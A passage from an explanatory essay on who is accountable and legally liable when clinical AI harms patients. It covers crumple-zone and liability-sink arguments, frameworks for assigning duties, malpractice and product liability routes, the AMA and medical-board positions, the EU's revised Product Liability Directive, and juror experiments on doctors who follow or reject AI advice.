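One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not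 to shut down the reactor.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the public paid far less attention to the people who had designed the control room and managed the plant. She also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Two famous accidents cannot show how common such misplaced blame is, but it is easy to see how it could happen in a hospital, where the radiologist's name is on the report but the patient has never heard of the file that records the producer's decision about testing.

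Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about the law. A liability sink absorbs legal liability that others ought to share, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declared in the paper's statement of interests that he was "a potential liability sink".

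Lawton and colleagues also worry about the effect on doctors. Clinicians involved in a serious error can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Learning from the mistake can help them recover, but this is difficult if nobody can explain what the software did, and they may learn only to avoid using it again.

They would prefer to change what the software does. A diabetes program, for example, could predict the results of each treatment instead of recommending one, and the doctor and patient could then decide together. Doctors might accept responsibility for such decisions more willingly because they would understand them. This approach suits choices between treatments, but it would not have helped the woman with the nodule, because the program gave no sign that there was anything to discuss.

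Patients can become crumple zones too, according to research cited in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025). For example, someone might blame the woman for not coming back sooner about her cough, although the hospital had told her in writing that her lungs looked normal.

An accountability vacuum can cause misplaced blame. If nobody has a clear duty to test new scanners, investigators will find no one assigned to that task and may blame the radiologist whose name is on the scan.

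### Naming who does what

The most direct reply is to assign the duties before anything goes wrong. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* proposes that a hospital should not be allowed to use a system without a document that names who is responsible for:

- developing the model and connecting it to other systems;
- testing it locally and monitoring it;
- training users and reviewing incidents;
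- suspending its use.

The document would also set out when one party hands over to another, and whom to alert if the system's performance worsens. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds a plan for going back to the old way of working and records that allow others to reconstruct what happened, but warns against recording everything merely as a defence. For autonomous eye screening, *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* would also have the organisation specify who deals with unreadable images and who follows up patients with a positive result, tasks that are easy to forget when no eye doctor is involved.

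The American Medical Association divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems for a similar reason. It argues that protecting patients requires each of them to be accountable for their own part, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

Named duties are a good answer to the problem of many hands, because they make it harder for people to assume that someone else is doing the work. But they might not have saved the woman with the nodule. When the hospital bought the program, it could have named a doctor to test it, and the doctor could have tested it properly on the old scanners. The new scanner arrived a year later through a different department. The document assigning the doctor this duty would have helped only if it had also barred anyone from connecting a new scanner until she had tested the program on it.

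Naming someone for a task is also of little use if that person has no time to do it. These proposals still need testing in hospitals to see whether they prevent harm or mainly produce paperwork. No list of duties can close a true responsibility gap, though monitoring can make surprises less frequent.

### Answering to the patient together

Bagave and colleagues favour joint accountability. In their account, the patient is the "principal", the person who entrusts a task to others. The "agent" is everyone who carries it out, from those who collect the data to the doctor who decides on treatment. Bagave and colleagues treat this chain as one agent because patients do not distinguish between its members and can be harmed by a failure anywhere in it. Regulators and other authorities form the "forum", which can demand explanations and impose penalties.

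Bagave and colleagues propose that each organisation remain accountable for its own product, such as the data, the model or the treatment plan, and for the process that produced it. Clinicians and the AI team would share accountability only for decisions about a patient's care, since both influence them. Bagave and colleagues expect this to reduce scapegoating and encourage the two groups to talk to each other.

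For the woman with the nodule, joint accountability could mean that the hospital and the producer have to investigate together and give her one explanation. She should not have to work out which organisation failed before anyone will answer her. Without joint accountability, the hospital might send her to the producer, which might reply that it cannot discuss individual patients.

Joint accountability does not settle who should have tested the scanner. Unless each party's duties are named, it could recreate the problem of many hands. It could also be unfair to the radiologist, who would share accountability with engineers whose work she could not inspect. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their framework and that how much accountability the parties can share remains an open question.

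Calling the patient the principal makes clear whom the others should answer to, but it also makes her sound more powerful than she is. A principal can normally give instructions and dismiss an agent who ignores them. This patient did not know that the program existed, and she could hardly dismiss its producer.

### One accountable person

A hospital could instead make one person accountable for each program. European law does something similar for medicines by requiring a named expert, called the Qualified Person, to certify every batch before the manufacturer can release it. England's safety standards for health software have long required both the producer and the NHS organisation that uses the product to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician.

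The main advantage is that everyone knows whom to ask. The department that bought the new scanner would have had one person to call, and she would have had a reason to read the appendix. Her job would be to make sure that someone had done each task and that the results fitted together, which nobody did in the lung nodule case. She would not need to understand every part of the program herself.

A hospital could make her the next crumple zone by appointing a junior doctor, giving her an hour a week for 30 programs and blaming her when one fails. The producer might also use her as an excuse not to warn anyone, but it has a duty to disclose the untested scanner whoever the hospital appoints.

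Making one person in each organisation accountable works best when everyone else has named duties too. That person needs enough time, access to the test results and the authority to switch off the AI program. If switching it off requires the finance director's approval, the hospital should make the finance director the accountable person.

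## Who is liable when something goes wrong

An accountable person can explain to a harmed patient what happened, but the patient may also need money for treatment and lost earnings. To get that money, she usually has to show that someone is legally liable. The woman with the missed lung nodule could sue the radiologist, the hospital and the producer, and would have to prove something different about each.

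### The main legal routes

| Defendant | Legal route | What the patient has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Malpractice | A competent radiologist would have found the nodule |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability | A hospital employee was negligent at work |
| Hospital | Negligence | The hospital itself was careless, for example in connecting an untested scanner |
| Producer | Product liability | The program had a defect in its design or its warnings |

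Whichever legal route she takes, the patient must also show that the mistake made her worse off. Suppose doctors could have cured 40% of patients like her when the program missed the nodule, but can cure only 5% now. Many courts ask whether a cure was more likely than not at the time of the mistake. A 40% chance doesn't meet that test, so she might get nothing, even though she has lost most of her chance of a cure. Some American states would compensate her for the lost chance.

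Malpractice is negligence by a professional. In *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024), the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says that the court compares the doctor with a competent colleague, and that why the doctor went wrong matters less. A radiologist therefore cannot count on automation bias as an excuse. Even the 40-second limit might not help her, because a court could decide that a competent radiologist would have refused to read scans that fast. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care could also come to include AI, in which case a doctor might be negligent for not using it.

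Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American radiologists work for private groups, so the hospital may not be vicariously liable for their negligence. The patient could still argue that the hospital was negligent in how it introduced the software. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, argues that guidance from CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could then use the guidance to show that a task was the hospital's responsibility. Hospitals that cannot afford to follow the guidance would be in a difficult position.

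A patient who sues under product liability law often does not have to prove that the producer was careless, but she does have to prove a defect, which may mean hiring experts to examine software she cannot see. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling protects the makers of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims under state law. Most AI devices reached the market through less strict review, which does not give the same protection.

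Contracts can then change who pays. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to cover the other's damages and legal costs. Suppose a court awards a patient $3 million, of which the producer owes 70% and the hospital 30%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the producer, it pays the producer's $2.1 million as well as its own $900,000. The patient receives the same amount, but the producer has less reason to fix the program.

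Hospitals can ask vendors to indemnify them, though ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* warns that vendors may resist a broad indemnity. A lawyer interviewed by Medical Economics (2026) said that many contracts disclaim most of the vendor's liability and require a physician to sign off on the AI's recommendations. He thought a vendor might still be liable if its program was "wholly deficient", for example because it had learned from false data.

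Such terms can also affect the patient's own claim. In Alabama, a family sued over a death that followed screening for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the screening tool's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

### Who had to warn whom about a surgical robot

In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. The surgeon had done many of these operations without a robot, but only two with one, both under an experienced colleague's supervision. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, had advised new users to begin with simple cases and avoid patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery. Taylor was obese and had had such surgery. He suffered serious complications, including a torn rectum, and died about four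 years later.

A jury decided in Intuitive's favour, but the trial judge had not told the jurors to consider whether the company also had a duty to warn the hospital. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the state's supreme court ruled that the company did have that duty and ordered a new trial.

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a producer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who then explains the risks. The court held that the doctrine did not remove the separate duty to warn the hospital as the buyer. The hospital decided which surgeons could use the robot, so it needed to know how much training surgeons required and which patients a beginner should not operate on.

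The ruling interpreted one state's product liability law, and courts elsewhere need not follow it, but its reasoning fits clinical AI well. In the lung nodule case, warning the radiologist about untested scanners would have helped little, because she did not buy the scanners. The producer needed to warn the hospital, and a list of three scanner makes in an appendix may not be an adequate warning.

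### The medical boards' position

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the 70 American boards that license and discipline doctors. In 2024, its members approved guidance that holds doctors responsible for clinical decisions, even if the hospital supplied the AI. According to Payne, doctors must be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's output, especially if the patient is harmed. Doctors who fail "to apply human judgment to any output of AI" violate their professional duties.

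This rule is clear, and it gives the patient one person who cannot blame the software. It also suits the powers of the boards, which can suspend a doctor's licence but have no authority over a software company. But the Federation recommended that boards look at how the law defines the practice of medicine. Kristi Kung, a healthcare lawyer, wondered whether this meant boards might one day license AI and so regulate its developers.

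The rule's weakness is the word "any", because a doctor who gets 200 drafts a day can't apply much judgement to each one. The guidance is voluntary for state boards, but it could still affect malpractice cases, since, as Kung points out, professional standards matter there as well as in licensing.

Medical boards do not award damages, so a board could discipline a doctor for approving a draft without reading it while a court made the producer pay most of the compensation. Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), argued for shared liability, but he overstated the guidance's effect when he objected that it made physicians "solely liable."

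Ehrenfeld made a similar complaint about a federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA also opposes the rule in its *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. But the rule requires only "reasonable efforts" to prevent discrimination, and it covers hospitals and many insurers as well as doctors.

### What the American Medical Association wants

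The AMA holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI tool's risks and prevent harm. Vaidya reports that in its October 2026 liability framework, the AMA argues that nobody should expect physicians to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA also criticizes vendors' indemnity clauses, according to Bruce. This criticism fits the AMA's principle, because an indemnity clause can make a hospital or practice pay for a fault it had no way to find.

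In November, the AMA adopted a policy calling for federal and state legislation. Its main demands, as Bettelheim describes them, would affect the parties as follows.

| Party | What the law would require or protect |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| AI developers | Adequate liability insurance, and disclosure of their products' limits and performance |
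| Hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a particular AI product | Responsibility for harmful errors that result |

Compulsory insurance matters most when the developer is small. If a court orders a start-up with $300,000 in the bank to pay a patient $2 million, she is unlikely to collect most of it. An insurer would also have a reason to ask how well the product works before covering it.

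The rule on required tools closely follows the AMA's principle. A hospital that requires its doctors to use a triage program takes away their choice of whether to rely on it, and the hospital can test the program more easily than they can. The AMA worries about plausible recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check the information the program used. Legal and medical experts also point to triage programs that misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

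The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from its policy. When it published its AI principles in 2023, Imaging Technology News reported its promise to seek limits on physicians' liability. The argument for those limits may still be right, but doctors' self-interest is a reason to check what patients would get in exchange. If a state limited doctors' liability first and passed the insurance requirement years later, or never, some patients would lose the claim that is easiest to bring and get nothing in return.

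Shielding doctors from liability could also make them less careful. A radiologist who knows that the producer will pay for missed nodules has less reason to spend an extra minute on a scan. The AMA could reply that doctors would still have their professional duties, reputation and concern for the patient, and that fear of a lawsuit does not give anyone more time. That reply is fair if a doctor has only 40 seconds per scan, but weaker if the doctor has ten minutes and doesn't look.

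How far the liability shield protects doctors would depend on what "as intended" means. Because producers define the intended use of their products, a producer could write in the manual that a physician must independently verify every output, then argue that a doctor who missed an error had not used the program as intended. The shield would then protect hardly anyone. If "as intended" meant only using the program on the right type of patient, the shield would protect even doctors who approved every output unread. A good law would have to account for how much checking was realistic in the time the doctor had.

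Cohen's position lies between the Federation's and the AMA's. He was surprised at how much the Federation's guidance emphasised physicians. He would put some liability on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and some on developers, though he acknowledged that patients face obstacles in suing developers.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. The directive counts software as a product, including AI and programs that run on a company's own servers. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, so volunteers who share code for insulin pumps are probably safe from claims under the directive.

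A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. Producers remain liable for defects that arise later from updates under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The producer in the earlier example, which learns in March that its sepsis threshold is dangerous and does nothing until September, could not defend itself by showing that the program met the standards that applied when it went on sale.

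The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps in two ways. First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The woman with the nodule could ask for the records showing which scanners the producer had tested.

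Second, the court must presume a defect if:

- the producer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The producer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A program that misses a nodule has not obviously malfunctioned, so this patient would probably rely on the complexity rule.

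The directive also makes a producer fully liable to the patient when a defective program and a careless radiologist together cause an injury, though the producer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or her employer. The producer can't use a contract to escape this liability. A licence that leaves final decisions to doctors would therefore give a producer less protection in Europe than it did in Alabama, although it might still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

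A hospital that substantially modifies a program can become liable as its manufacturer, but only if it acts outside the original producer's control. A change that the producer approved counts as within its control. A producer that recommends hospitals retrain a program on their own patients' data could therefore remain liable for the result, while a hospital that retrained it without permission would take on the risk of liability.

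None of this makes it easier to sue a doctor or a hospital for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have given people harmed by AI similar help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

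Patients therefore depend on national law when a hospital is at fault. Some of these laws help them. In Germany, for example, a doctor who makes a gross error generally has to prove that it did not cause the injury. But in many countries, the woman with the nodule might find it easier to get the producer's test results than to prove that the hospital should have run its own tests.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

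In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice cases that reach trial. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults judged a physician's liability after each reading one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

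In an experiment, jurors judged physicians who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it, which suggests that rejecting such advice carries a legal risk. Legal scholars had warned of a different risk, that doctors would increase their risk of liability by following unusual advice from AI. But physicians who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage with jurors.

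Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues later tested how more than 1,300 adults judged radiologists' liability in two cases. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with about 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and about 64%. A radiologist whose AI made the same mistake was not clearly better protected than one who used no AI.

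Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that jurors were less harsh when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 brain scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 500 scans, including 90 of those 100. The other 410 flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismissed a flag without looking at the scan would be right 82% of the time. But a jury hears only about a case in which the flag was correct and the patient was harmed, so without the error rate it may assume that the AI is nearly always right.

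Radiologists who fear such a jury could order another test for every flag. In the example, that would mean 410 unnecessary tests to follow up 90 bleeds. Bernstein worries about such defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. His group found that jurors could be less likely to blame a doctor who double-checks the AI's results, though only doctors with enough time could do so.

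These experiments are limited because participants read short descriptions instead of hearing days of testimony from opposing experts, and because most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. In some countries, the judgement depends on court-appointed experts, who might be less impressed by an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a randomised cross-national trial, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Judging by the title, following the advice can reduce a doctor's liability, but that would justify following it only when doing so is good for the patient.

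### Where liability and control come apart

Jurors may hold doctors liable for AI errors because doctors seem to control the technology, even when they don't. Johns Hopkins University researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. Clinicians thus become liability sinks, and a contract that requires their signature makes them look even more in control.

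The United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation on the same assumption, that the physician controls the decision. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Payne, explains that Congress saw the decision as still "firmly" the physician's. A producer can therefore use the physician's supposed control both to avoid regulation and to defend itself in court. In the experiments that gave physicians flawed advice, that control was often weak.

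Vicarious liability corrects part of the mismatch. If the radiologist is an employee, the hospital normally has to pay for her mistake. Because the hospital also decides how many scans she reads, it has a financial reason to give her more time. The correction fails if she works for an outside group, because the hospital can set the pace while someone else's insurer pays.

Others, such as insurers and regulators, have control but little liability. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and a federal law largely prevents them from suing the insurer for harm caused by wrongly refusing coverage. They can usually recover only the benefit the insurer should have paid for. If an insurer uses software to cut short a patient's stay in a nursing home and she falls at home and breaks her hip, it might owe her the cost of the missing days but nothing for the injury. Regulators are also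 hard to sue over their policy decisions, however influential those decisions are.

Liability does not have to match control exactly. Strict liability makes producers pay for some defects they could not reasonably have found, because they can spread the cost across their customers more easily than an injured patient can bear it. A hospital pays for a nurse's mistake for a similar reason. But someone who has to pay for a mistake should have a way to reduce the risk, such as better testing, more staff or a higher price, and a radiologist with 40 seconds per scan has none of these.

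When AI acts without a doctor, the usual defendant is missing. If no physician reviews a prescription renewal in Utah, a court has no doctor's decision to compare with a competent colleague's. It would have to judge the company that wrote the chatbot's questions, and decide whether to hold the chatbot to the standard of a doctor, a pharmacist or a safe product. Doctronic's malpractice insurance might compensate a patient, but it does not settle which standard applies. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. The company could reasonably bear most of it for renewals that nobody reviews, since it chooses the questions, sees the results and can stop the program. The state also has control because it waives the prescribing laws, but a patient would probably find it much harder to recover anything from the state.
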